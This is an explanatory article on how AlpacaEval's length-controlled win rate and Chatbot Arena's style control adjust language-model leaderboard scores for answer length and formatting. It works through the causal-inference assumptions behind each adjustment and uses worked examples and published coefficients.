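# Length-controlled win rates in language model evaluation and their causal assumptions

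## Pairwise comparisons, answer length and the causal terms needed

A length-controlled win rate estimates how often a judge would prefer one language model's answers to those of a reference model if both sets of answers were equally long. Researchers introduced these scores because longer answers tend to win head-to-head comparisons, so a developer can raise a model's position on a public leaderboard by making it write more. The best-known version belongs to AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark from Stanford University. Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, has a similar correction called style control, which covers formatting as well as length.

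Both corrections concern the verdict a judge would have given on answers of a different length. Understanding them requires some statistics of paired comparison and a few terms from causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with "what if" questions.

### From comparisons to scores

In a pairwise comparison, two models answer the same prompt and a judge picks the better answer. On Chatbot Arena, the judge is a person who writes a prompt and reads two answers labelled "Model A" and "Model B". According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the judge can then vote for either answer, call a tie or mark both answers as bad. The site chooses which two models appear and reveals their names only after the vote.

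AlpacaEval replaces the human judge with a language model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a set-up in which a baseline model (then GPT-4 Turbo) and the model under evaluation answer the same 805 instructions. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo reads the two answers to each instruction in random order and outputs a probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. This costs far less than collecting live votes, so developers can run it repeatedly while building a model.

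The raw win rate is the average of those probabilities, times 100. With three instructions and probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the win rate would be 70%. By this definition, a model compared with itself scores 50%, and if a model scores 70% against the baseline, the baseline scores 30% against the model. With human votes, the calculation counts wins and applies some rule for ties. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), which analyses Arena votes, counts a tie as half a win for each side and drops the "both bad" votes.

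A simple share of wins works on AlpacaEval because every model faces the same opponent. On Chatbot Arena the opponents vary, and a model that happens to meet weak ones will win more often than it deserves. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, deals with this by giving every model a score *s* and assuming that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference, which turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives 50%, and as the difference grows in either direction, the probability approaches 0% or 100% without reaching it. Adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on score differences.

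*VisionArena* (2024), which applies the method to models that read images, describes how to fit the scores with logistic regression. Each vote becomes a row of data with +1 for the model shown first, −1 for the model shown second and 0 for every other model, and the row also records whether the first model won. The regression then finds the scores that minimize cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the predicted probability of the actual result shrinks.

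The inverse of the logistic function is the log-odds. If A wins with probability *p*, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*) and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of A beating B equal the difference between their scores, which is why adjustments for length are usually written on this scale. Leaderboards show these scores as larger numbers. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil explain in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that the Arena team multiplies the coefficients by 400 and adds 1000 to make them look like chess ratings, and they call this change purely cosmetic.

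On the usual chess scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A gap of 100 points therefore means odds of 10^(100/400), or about 1.78 to 1, which is a log-odds of 0.58 and a win probability of 64%. The same 100 points raise the win probability less when it is already high. If A already beats B 90% of the time, another 100 points raise that only to 94%.

### Why the longer answer won

Suppose someone asks, "Can I freeze cooked rice?" Model A says yes in 30 words and advises cooling it quickly and freezing it in portions. Model B's 150-word answer gives the same advice, adds that rice left for hours at room temperature can make people ill even after reheating, and ends with a paragraph on how convenient a well-stocked freezer is. The judge prefers Model B's answer.

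The judge may have preferred Model B's answer because it included a useful warning about warm rice, which Model A left out. Or the judge may simply favour longer answers, in which case the paragraph about the freezer helped as much as the warning did. We have only the two texts and the verdict for B, and both explanations fit them.

Even a large number of votes does not by itself show why judges prefer longer answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared answers to clinical questions, found that winning answers were systematically longer than losing ones, and took this as a sign of verbosity bias. But winning answers would also be longer if the extra words contained something judges rightly valued, even something unrelated to safety.

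There is evidence for both accounts. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had a GPT-4 judge compare ordinary GPT-4 answers with altered ones. Repeating the same text three times lowered an answer's win rate below 50%, while asking for more detail raised it. This judge was therefore not responding to length alone, but such repetition is an obvious defect, so the result is weak evidence about smoother padding. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested padding more directly, using 50 pairs in which one answer was an expansion of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge should have declared a tie. Llama 3.3-70B chose the longer answer more often than the shorter by a margin of 44 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 40. GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter answer by 12 points.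 Yet when the shorter answer was truncated, all five judges in the study picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Fifty pairs is a small sample, but the results suggest that a judge can reward both padding and completeness, and that the balance between them varies by judge.

Human judges are not neutral about length either. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model judges, compared their preference for longer answers with that of human raters. GPT-4o-mini's preference was 11.3 points stronger than the humans', and Qwen2.5-7B's was 1.9 points weaker.

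### A diagram of the problem

Causal diagrams help to keep such accounts apart. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second, or at least its probability. The arrows may not form a loop. The rice example needs five points: the model, the prompt, the length of the answer, its unmeasured quality (whatever makes it better and is not in the data, such as the warning about warm rice) and the judge's preference. The arrows run as follows:

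- From the model to length, because some models are wordier than others; to unmeasured quality, because some know more; and straight to preference, for things like tone and formatting.
- From the prompt to length, to unmeasured quality and to preference, because questions differ in how much they call for, how hard they are and what the person asking wants.
- From unmeasured quality to length, because a further point takes further words, and to preference.
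- From length to preference, because the judge may like long answers as such.

Each of these arrows is an assumption, and someone could reasonably draw the diagram differently. For instance, if a developer imposed a word limit, length would affect quality, since a short answer has room for fewer points. A diagram without loops cannot include both an arrow from length to quality and one from quality to length.

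Three of the terms describe positions in a diagram like this one. A **confounder** is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlated even if neither affects the other. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, give the example of bookshelves and gum disease. People with more bookshelves have healthier gums, but only because wealth and education affect both. In the rice example, the prompt is a confounder of length and preference. Someone who asks for a full guide to storing food will get long answers and will probably also reward thoroughness. Unmeasured quality is another confounder, since knowledge of the risk of warm rice makes an answer both longer and better.

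A **mediator** lies on the path from a cause to its outcome. If model B gives a long answer because it is wordy, and the judge likes long answers, length is a mediator between the choice of model and the preference. Researchers have not used "mediator" and "confounder" consistently. Dubois and colleagues treat length as an unwanted mediator but also call it a "confounder" in places, and *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), on length bias in the training of language models, draws it as a confounding factor. The distinction matters because researchers are usually advised to hold a confounder fixed, but holding a mediator fixed removes part of the effect under study.

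A **collider** is a variable with two causes, and holding it fixed creates an association between them. Bashir and colleagues give the example of a patient who keeps very clean teeth and still has gum disease. Since poor cleaning is not to blame, a faulty immune response becomes much more likely, even though cleaning and immunity may be unrelated in the general population. Length is a collider as well as a mediator in the diagram above, because both the model's habits and the amount worth saying affect it. Suppose we compare only answers of about 150 words. Model B habitually writes that much, but Model A rarely does, so when Model A reaches 150 words there was probably a lot worth saying. Within this group, Model A's answers will therefore look richer in content than its answers usually are.

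### Total and controlled direct effects

A **potential outcome** is the result that would occur under a stated condition, whether or not that condition came about. For the rice question, the opponent is always Model A's usual 30-word answer. The candidate answer can come from Model A or Model B, and it can be the same length as the opponent or 120 words longer, which gives four potential outcomes. The invented figures below are the judge's chances of preferring the candidate in each case, averaged over many such questions.

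| Who writes the candidate answer | Same length as the opponent | 120 words longer |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 69% |
| Model B | 60% | 77% |

Without any intervention on length, Model B writes the longer answer, so a single comparison between the two models belongs in the bottom right cell and the other three verdicts never occur. Medical researchers face the same problem. *Exploring mechanisms of action in clinical trials of complex surgical interventions* describes four potential outcomes for each patient, depending on whether the patient has an operation and whether they have an additional treatment. The researchers see only one of these outcomes.

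The **total effect** is the change in the judge's preference when one model replaces another, through every path, including length. With Model A as the candidate at its usual length, the win rate is 50%, because the judge is comparing Model A's answer with itself. With Model B as the candidate at its usual length, the win rate is 77%. The total effect is therefore 27 percentage points, which is Model B's raw win rate minus 50%.

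The **controlled direct effect** is the change from swapping models while the length difference is held at a set value. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines it for a cause X, an outcome Y and a mediator Z as

CDE_z = E[Y(x, z) − Y(x*, z)],

where *x* and *x\** are the two settings of the cause, *z* is the chosen value of the mediator and E stands for the average. For the rice example, *x* is Model B, *x\** is Model A and *z* is the length difference. At equal length the controlled direct effect is 60 − 50 = 10 points. With the candidate 120 words longer, it is 77 − 69 = 8 points.

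Pearl uses an example from earlier work that shows why the direct effect can be useful. A birth-control pill may cause blood clots, but it also prevents pregnancies, which cause clots themselves. The pill's total effect on clots therefore depends on how likely the women studied are to become pregnant, while its direct effect describes the pill itself.

A controlled direct effect is incomplete without a stated value for the mediator, because the effect can change a good deal with that value. In the rice example, Model B's advantage on the log-odds scale is 0.4 in both columns, so the gap between 10 points and 8 comes only from the logistic curve. Pearl describes a more drastic case, in which a drug works for a patient only in the presence of aspirin. The drug has no direct effect on this patient when aspirin is held at zero, but it does when aspirin is held at some other level.

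### What a regression adjustment does

A regression adjustment works in two steps. An analyst first fits an equation that predicts the outcome from several variables, and then uses the equation to predict the outcome with one of those variables set to a chosen value. For Models A and B, the fitted equation might be

log-odds that B wins = 0.4 + 0.8 × (extra words in B's answer / 120).

The 0.8 is the length coefficient. With 120 extra words, the equation gives a log-odds of 1.2 and a win probability of 77%. With no extra words, it gives a log-odds of 0.4 and a win probability of 60%, which is the adjusted figure. AlpacaEval also sets the length difference to zero, while style control adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry regression.

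The split between 0.4 and 0.8 can be estimated only because the length gap varies across comparisons. If Model B's answers were always exactly 120 words longer, 0 and 1.2 would fit the votes just as well, because only the sum would affect the fit.

The result is a prediction, which Bashir and colleagues distinguish from an estimate of what would happen if someone intervened. Yellow fingertips may help predict gum disease because smokers have them, but cleaning the fingers would not cure the disease. The 60% from the equation is the win rate that past votes imply for a length gap of zero, whereas the 60% in the table is how often the judge would prefer Model B if someone made it answer in 30 words. The two figures match here only because the example is invented.

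## How AlpacaEval computes a length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval adjusts win rates in the same two steps as the example with Models A and B, but its regression adds a term for the instruction and models the effect of length as a curve. Its fitting procedure also keeps old scores stable when developers submit new models.

Each of the benchmark's 805 instructions is a single request. Its designers chose them to resemble what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford. The first baseline was OpenAI's text-davinci-003. In January 2024, version 2.0 made GPT-4 Turbo both the baseline and the judge. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, the new judge outputs a single token, and the software calculates the probability of a win from the token probabilities.

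### Why researchers came to distrust raw win rates

The original AlpacaEval randomized the order of the two answers so that a judge's preference for the first or second position would cancel out. It did not correct for length, because the human raters in its data also tended to prefer longer answers. When two answers differed by more than 30 characters, the human raters chose the longer one 64% of the time and the original GPT-4 judge did so 68% of the time. A rule that always picked the longer answer agreed with the majority of raters in 62.2% of cases, while a single human rater agreed with the others in 65.7%. Chance agreement is about 50%, so the length rule achieved more than three quarters of a human rater's improvement over chance.

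A judge that shares human tastes can reasonably stand in for humans as long as nobody exploits those tastes. Dubois and colleagues report that this condition failed once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, because models could score higher by exploiting the judge's biases in ways that would probably not have worked on people. Asking the baseline model for as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%.

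One earlier warning was a 2023 finding cited by Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) in *RainbowPO*. Among models with 13 billion parameters that researchers had compared with text-davinci-003, win rates had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in a model's answers. The correlation does not prove that the judge was rewarding padding, but it meant that the win rate could add little information to a token count. An older copy of Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* listed each model's answer length beside its win rate, with a caution that the judges might favour longer outputs, but readers had to adjust for length themselves.

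### The regression

Dubois and colleagues model the probability that the judge prefers the evaluated model *m* to the baseline *b* on instruction *x* as

P(m wins on x) = logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m,b · tanh(Δ / SD(Δ)) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ].

Here Δ is the length of *m*'s answer minus the length of *b*'s answer, and SD(Δ) is the standard deviation of those differences. AlpacaEval adds the three terms on the log-odds scale.

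**The model term**, θ_m − θ_b, corresponds to the score difference in the Bradley-Terry model and to the 0.4 in the equation for Models A and B.

**The length term** contains the length coefficient, φ. The formula divides the length gap by its standard deviation but does not subtract the average gap, so two answers of equal length give exactly zero. The tanh function then flattens large gaps, turning one standard deviation into 0.76, two into 0.96 and three into 0.995. Dubois and colleagues chose tanh because they expected strongly diminishing returns to length. However long an answer gets, the length term cannot change the log-odds by more than φ.

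**The instruction term** accounts for the baseline being better at some tasks than others. If GPT-4 Turbo is unusually good at coding, most other models will lose to it on coding instructions. The number γ_x describes how hard instruction *x* is for the baseline, and ψ describes how closely a given model's chances of winning follow that difficulty. The term is meant to explain some of the variation between instructions, which makes the other estimates more precise. It does not remove any influence of length by itself, because the choice of model has no effect on γ_x.

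To obtain the length-controlled win rate, the software sets Δ to zero on every instruction and averages the predictions:

LC win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ].

The judge's verdicts enter this formula only through the fitted coefficients, whereas the raw win rate averages the verdicts directly.

In an invented example with only three instructions, a terse model has a model term of −0.5, a length coefficient of 0.6 and a ψ difference of 1.

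| Instruction | γ | Length gap, in standard deviations | Predicted win rate at actual length | Predicted win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 51% | 62% |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | 25% | 38% |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 12% | 18% |
| Average | | | 30% | 39% |

For the first instruction, the log-odds at actual length are −0.5 + 1 − 0.6 × 0.76, or about 0.04. Removing the length term leaves 0.5, a win probability of 62%. The third instruction has the same length gap and gets the same increase in log-odds, but its win probability rises by only 6 points because it starts where the logistic curve is flatter.

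### Fitting the coefficients

Like the Bradley-Terry fit, this regression minimizes cross-entropy, except that the outcomes are the judge's probabilities. Every model faces the same baseline, so Dubois and colleagues can drop θ_b and ψ_b and let the evaluated model's own coefficients absorb them. That leaves three unknown numbers for each model and one for each instruction. With 128 models there would be 1,189 unknowns and 103,040 verdicts from which to estimate them. The fitting proceeds as follows:

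1. A joint regression on all the models estimates γ for every instruction. This step fixes ψ_m − ψ_b at 1 for every model. Without some such rule, doubling every γ and halving every ψ would give identical predictions, and the data could not settle the scale.
2. The software keeps those γ values and fits θ, φ and ψ again for each model separately, using only that model's verdicts.
3. To limit overfitting, the procedure combines a penalty on large coefficients (L2 regularization) with five-fold cross-validation. Cross-validation divides the data into five parts and repeatedly tests a fit on the part left out of it.
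4. A further weak penalty applies to the length coefficient, because a developer could otherwise cut short the answers that a model does badly on and have the regression blame their length for the losses.

Because the second step fits each model separately, a new submission does not change any score already on the leaderboard. In a Bradley-Terry regression, by contrast, new votes on one pair of models can shift the scores of others. The drawback of separate fits is that the γ values become dated. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that refitting these values with each new model would give better estimates, but they did not think the improvement justified constantly revising the leaderboard.

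### Keeping the properties of a win rate

Dubois and colleagues wanted the adjusted number to behave like a raw win rate, which limited the equations they could use. Under the identity property, a model scores 50% against itself. This holds because, if *m* and *b* are the same model, θ_m − θ_b, ψ_m − ψ_b and the length gap between their identical answers are all zero.

The symmetry property (the two sides' win rates add up to 100%) holds because swapping *m* and *b* changes the sign of every term in the sum. The length term changes sign because the swap reverses the length gap and tanh(−a) = −tanh(a). Adding other features to the regression, such as a difference in the number of bullet points, would preserve both properties if those features also change sign when the models are swapped.

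Cruder corrections can fail these tests. For example, dividing a model's win rate by the ratio of its answer length to the baseline's would give a score of 120% to a model that won 60% of its comparisons with answers half as long as the baseline's.

The regression can also predict the win rate between two models that the judge never compared with each other, by subtracting one model's coefficients from the other's. Dubois and colleagues use this to recompute the leaderboard with any listed model as the baseline. Much like Bradley-Terry scores, these predictions assume that a model's results against one opponent, here GPT-4 Turbo, predict its results against other opponents.

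### Two models that changed places

The leaderboard of 19 March 2024 shows how much the adjustment could matter. Its "gpt4" entry is an earlier GPT-4 than the Turbo baseline. Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO-best-of-16 is an open model trained on preference data. It wrote 16 answers to each instruction, and a ranking model selected the best one.

| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
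|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0 | 50.0 | none |
| gpt4 | 1,365 | 23.6 | 38.1 | up 8 |
| gpt4_0613 | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | up 20 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO-best-of-16 | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | down 8 |
| guanaco-7b | 1,364 | 2.9 | 2.9 | down 7 |

The Snorkel model led gpt4 by 11.3 points on raw win rate, but gpt4 led by 8.1 points after the adjustment. gpt4 rose from 11th place to 3rd, and the Snorkel model fell from 2nd to 10th. The adjustment roughly doubled gpt4's odds of winning and cut the Snorkel model's by about a fifth. Their average lengths were similarly far from the baseline's, with gpt4's 684 characters shorter and the Snorkel model's 567 longer, so the adjustment is not a fixed amount per character.

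The guanaco-7b row is a clearer example. Its answers were on average one character shorter than gpt4's, yet its score did not change. If its odds had doubled too, its score would have been about 5.6%. Each model has its own length coefficient, and the most likely explanation is that the judge rejected guanaco-7b's answers whether they were long or short, so there was almost no relation between length and winning for the regression to fit. The model still fell seven places because the scores of others around it rose.

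Proprietary models, which often wrote shorter answers, generally rose on the leaderboard. The largest falls were among open models trained with human or AI feedback. Dubois and colleagues find this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's preference for longer answers. But the leaderboard would look the same if that training had also taught the models to include useful material that shorter answers left out.

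### Two simpler corrections

Before settling on the regression, Dubois and colleagues considered two methods that others had proposed. One, the **length-balanced win rate**, splits the instructions into those where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and those where it is shorter, computes a win rate for each group and averages the two. If a model wins 40% of 700 comparisons where its answer is longer and 20% of 105 where it is shorter, its raw win rate is 37.4% and its length-balanced win rate is 30%. This method needs no assumption about the shape of the length effect, but it gives a small group as much weight as a large one. If a model wrote the shorter answer on only five instructions, reversing one of those verdicts would move the final score by 10 percentage points.

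The **length-normalized win rate** divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference. Dubois and colleagues tried several functions and kept the one that performed best, a logistic curve with adjustable steepness. The metric is easy to compute, but it applies one correction to a model's whole score and doesn't account for how the judge's verdicts on that model vary with length.

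| Method | Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena | Sensitivity to prompts about length |
|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% |
| Length-normalized | 0.96 | 15% |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% |

The last column shows how much a model's win rate varies, relative to the rate itself, when a prompt asks for concise, standard or detailed answers. The regression does best on both measures. The length-normalized rate was less vulnerable to the truncation of poor answers, which raised it by 3.6 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression and 40.8 for the length-balanced rate. Dubois and colleagues still preferred the regression, partly because its result can be read as a win rate and partly because they regard it as an estimate of a direct effect.

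### What the correlation with Chatbot Arena can show

A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and it equals 1 when they put every model in the same order. Dubois and colleagues computed it for the 38 models with both an AlpacaEval score and a Chatbot Arena rating. With 38 models and no ties, a correlation of 0.94 means that a model's two ranks typically differ by about 3.8 places (the root-mean-square difference), and a correlation of 0.98 means they differ by about 2.2. This improvement is useful to developers who want a cheap forecast of their model's Arena rank.

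The evidence for the gain is only moderately strong. Dubois and colleagues tested it with a bootstrap, which repeats a calculation on random resamples of the data to see how much the result depends on which cases were included. The p-value was 0.07, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. They also compared their candidate methods by their correlation with Arena, which tends to overstate the correlation of whichever method comes out ahead.

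Even if the gain were certain, it would not show that the regression correctly estimates the win rate at equal lengths, because length also influenced the people voting on Arena. *Does style matter?* (August 2024), a post by LMSYS, the team behind Arena, reports that the ranking changed after controlling for length and formatting, and that length was the dominant style factor. Dubois and colleagues had compared their scores with the unadjusted Arena ratings some months earlier, so even a score free of length effects would have been compared with ratings that still reflected length.

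Suppose that models differ in quality and wordiness, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Let the raw AlpacaEval score be quality plus wordiness, and let the Arena score be quality plus 0.3 times wordiness, since people care less about length than the model judge does. The Pearson correlation between the two scores is 0.88. Removing wordiness from the AlpacaEval score completely raises it to 0.96, but removing only 70% of it raises it to 1. The AlpacaEval score therefore predicts the Arena score best when the correction leaves in as much length preference as the human voters have.

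If people instead put a weight of 0.6 on wordiness, the raw scores have a correlation of 0.97, and removing the judge's length preference completely lowers it to 0.86, so a perfect causal adjustment would look like a mistake. The observed rise from 0.94 to 0.98 is consistent with the GPT-4 Turbo judge favouring length considerably more than Arena voters did. It does not show whether the regression removed too much of the judge's length preference, too little or the right amount.

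The correlation could also rise without a correct adjustment. Many of the longest answers came from open models trained on preference data, and that training may also have produced a tone or layout that appealed to the GPT-4 judge more than to people. A penalty on length would then bring the ranking closer to Arena's partly by lowering the scores of models with those other traits. The Spearman correlation also depends only on the order of the scores. If every length-controlled win rate were halved, the correlation would still be 0.98, so it doesn't support the claim that gpt4 would win 38.1% of comparisons at equal length.

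Dubois and colleagues call Arena, their target, only a "silver standard" and accept that internet users may judge by surface features and overlook qualities that are harder to check, such as factual accuracy.

### How researchers have used the metric since

These results describe the models of early 2024. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary page from a software vendor, the latest official leaderboard dates from 27 December 2024 and includes no frontier models released in 2026. AlpacaEval's main use has moved from ranking well-known chatbots to comparing training methods. Readers also need to check whether a paper reports the raw or the length-controlled win rate. For example, EvalScope, a toolkit for testing language models, can run AlpacaEval with a GPT-4 Turbo baseline, but according to its documentation it currently supports only the raw win rate.

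Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with several versions of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. These versions included SimPO, which takes answer length into account during training, and RainbowPO, their own combination of techniques. They used the length-controlled win rate as a main measure and repeated the evaluation with Llama 3 70B as the judge.

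| Training method | Average length | Length-controlled, GPT-4 Turbo judge | Raw, GPT-4 Turbo judge | Length-controlled, Llama judge | Raw, Llama judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2,284 | 43.7 | 43.9 | 60.1 | 58.2 |
| SimPO | 1,843 | 48.4 | 44.6 | 60.9 | 56.5 |
| RainbowPO | 1,878 | 51.7 | 47.9 | 63.9 | 59.7 |

RainbowPO comes first in every column, with or without the length adjustment. Whether SimPO is clearly better than DPO depends on both the adjustment and the choice of judge. With the GPT-4 Turbo judge, SimPO leads by under 1 point on raw win rate, which is less than the uncertainty of about 1.5 points that Zhao and colleagues give for each score. After adjustment, it leads by nearly 5 points. With the Llama judge, DPO leads on raw win rate, and SimPO leads by under 1 point after adjustment.

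Dubois and colleagues had found more stable rankings across judges in a smaller test. Three judges ranked five models in the same order, although Mistral Large's length-controlled win rate ranged from 28.2% to 45.5% depending on the judge. Those models differed more in overall ability than variants of a single 8B model do, which may be why the order held.

Later work has also applied the regression outside the benchmark on which Dubois and colleagues tested it. In *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025) trained models to adapt their answers to individual users. Their main test used its own set of 300 questions, with GPT-4o as the baseline and GPT-4.1 as the judge. They used a "minimal" version of the regression that omits the instruction term, which makes sense for new questions because estimating the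 difficulty of each one requires verdicts on many models. Without that term, every instruction has the same predicted win rate at equal length, and the adjusted score is the logistic function of θ_m − θ_b. The correlation of 0.98 with Arena was measured with the original questions, baseline and judge, so it is not direct evidence about this new combination.

Zhu and colleagues describe the method as removing length "as a confounding factor", but it barely changed the scores of two of their models. One, trained with a conventional reward model, wrote answers averaging 995 tokens and had a raw win rate of 51.65% and a length-controlled rate of 51.78%. The other, trained with a reward model that writes critiques, averaged 409 tokens, and its score went from 58.86% to 59.50%. The corrections differed by only about half a percentage point, although the first model's answers were more than twice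 as long. Length may have had little effect on the judge's preferences on these questions. Each model's length gap with GPT-4o may also have varied too little across questions for the regression to separate the effect of length from the effect of the model.

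## How Chatbot Arena and later leaderboards control for style

In August 2024, many users thought that GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model, ranked too high on Chatbot Arena and that Anthropic's Claude models ranked too low. LMSYS introduced style control to find out how much the presentation of answers contributed to these rankings. Like AlpacaEval's correction, style control is a regression with a length term, but it is applied to human votes on varying pairs of models.

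### Adding style features to the Bradley-Terry regression

Style control keeps the score difference from the Bradley-Terry model and adds a term for each measured difference in style:

log-odds that A wins = s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

The four *z* values are the differences between the two answers in length (in tokens) and in their numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. Each γ is the change in the log-odds per unit of that difference, so the γ for length is the length coefficient. The regression estimates the model scores and the γ values together from the same votes. LMSYS describes the length difference as having its own Arena score, like another competitor.

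When two answers match on all four length and formatting features, the style terms are zero and the predicted win rate depends only on the models' scores. The gap between two models on the style-controlled leaderboard therefore predicts how often one would beat the other when their answers match on these features.

Style control measures length differences in relative terms:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

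LMSYS divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length. It explains this choice with two pairs of answers that each differ by 20 tokens. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens are about equally long, and their difference is 0.02, ignoring the sign. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens are very different in length, and their difference is 0.33. The regression uses a normalized version of this number, so that one unit is one standard deviation across all votes. The same formula applies to headers, bold phrases and lists. Before normalization, an answer with one bold phrase therefore differs from an answer with none by the maximum of 1, as does an answer with twenty.

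Arena's formula, like AlpacaEval's, uses the tanh curve to flatten large gaps in length. If *r* is the ratio of the two lengths, A/B, then (A − B)/(A + B) equals tanh(½ ln *r*). AlpacaEval applies the curve to the difference in length, while Arena applies it to the ratio. On Arena, an answer three times as long as its rival gets a value of 0.5 whether the lengths are 300 and 100 tokens or 3,000 and 1,000.

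For example, if one model always writes three times as much as another, and the standard deviation of the relative difference is 0.3 (an invented figure), the length gap is 0.5/0.3, or 1.67 standard deviations. With LMSYS's length coefficient of 0.249, this gap adds 0.42 to the wordier model's log-odds, or about 72 points on the leaderboard's scale. If that model led by 50 points before the adjustment, it would trail by about 22 points after it.

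### One length coefficient for all models

AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each model, whereas style control estimates a single coefficient for all models. On AlpacaEval, the adjustment left guanaco-7b's very low win rate unchanged. Under style control, a similarly weak model with short answers would get the same upward adjustment as a strong model with equally short answers. The size of style control's correction depends on how a model writes compared with its opponents, and hardly at all on whether length predicts its own wins and losses.

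Sharing a coefficient across models also has advantages. If one model's answers were always longer than its opponents' by the same proportion, votes on that model alone could not separate the effect of length from the effect of the model, but the coefficient could still be estimated from votes on other models. Sharing also makes manipulation harder. A developer who cuts short a model's worst answers may distort that model's own coefficient on AlpacaEval, but votes on one model have little influence on a coefficient estimated from votes on all models.

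Chatbot Arena's style control assumes that a given relative difference in length shifts the log-odds of winning by the same amount for every model and every kind of prompt. It has no counterpart to AlpacaEval's instruction term, because Arena's users write their own prompts and few prompts recur often enough to estimate their difficulty.

The coefficients also measure different judges' responses to length, GPT-4 Turbo's in AlpacaEval and the average response of the people who voted in Arena. A model could therefore gain from one adjustment and lose from the other even if both are calculated correctly.

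### The coefficients of August 2024

LMSYS fitted the regression with length alone, with formatting alone and with both.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

In the full regression, a length advantage of one standard deviation multiplies an answer's odds of winning by e^0.249, or 1.28. Between evenly matched models, that raises its chance of winning from 50% to 56%. The same advantage in lists raises it by less than one percentage point.

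The list coefficient falls by 72% once length enters the regression, from 0.111 to 0.031. Answers with more lists tend to be longer, so a regression without length gives lists the credit for both. In a linear regression, the relationship is exact:

list coefficient without length = list coefficient with length + length coefficient × extra length that accompanies lists.

For logistic regression it is only approximate, but it gives a rough idea of the overlap. The published numbers fit if the last quantity is about 0.32, since 0.031 + 0.249 × 0.32 = 0.111. An answer one standard deviation ahead on lists would then typically be about a third of a standard deviation ahead on length, even if both answers had the same number of headers and bold phrases.

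Adding the formatting features to the regression lowers the length coefficient only from 0.267 to 0.249, because the formatting coefficients are so small. LMSYS therefore called the formatting effects second-order, which is fair as a comparison of the four features it measured. But the length coefficient can also include the effects of anything correlated with length that the regression omits, and LMSYS warns of unobserved confounders such as a correlation between length and substantive quality. If someone could measure completeness and add it to the regression, the length coefficient might shrink as the list coefficient did.

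### Which models moved

Before the adjustment, five of the models in LMSYS's comparison shared sixth place. Style control spread them from 4th to 18th.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
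| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |

These shifts went in the direction sceptical users expected. GPT-4o-mini fell five places and Claude 3 Opus rose six. Both models moved further on Arena's "hard prompts", where GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th.

A model's rank also depends on which style features are controlled for. Claude 3 Opus gains two places when controlling for length alone but eight when controlling for formatting alone, even though length has the largest coefficient. The correction multiplies each coefficient by how much the model uses that feature, and Opus apparently used little formatting compared with its rivals. The formatting coefficients are also larger when length is left out, because they then capture part of its effect. With both controls, Opus ranks 10th. The two controls move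 the May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro in opposite directions, and applying both leaves its rank unchanged.

### Tone, emojis and a new default

Style can include more than length and Markdown. In 2025, Arena (the site's current name) added the number of emojis and the tone of the answers to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the chatbot's tone in each conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, with instructions to ignore the user's messages. After this adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7, which had a more neutral style, rose. Positive tone kept a strong positive coefficient even when Arena left out the formatting features.

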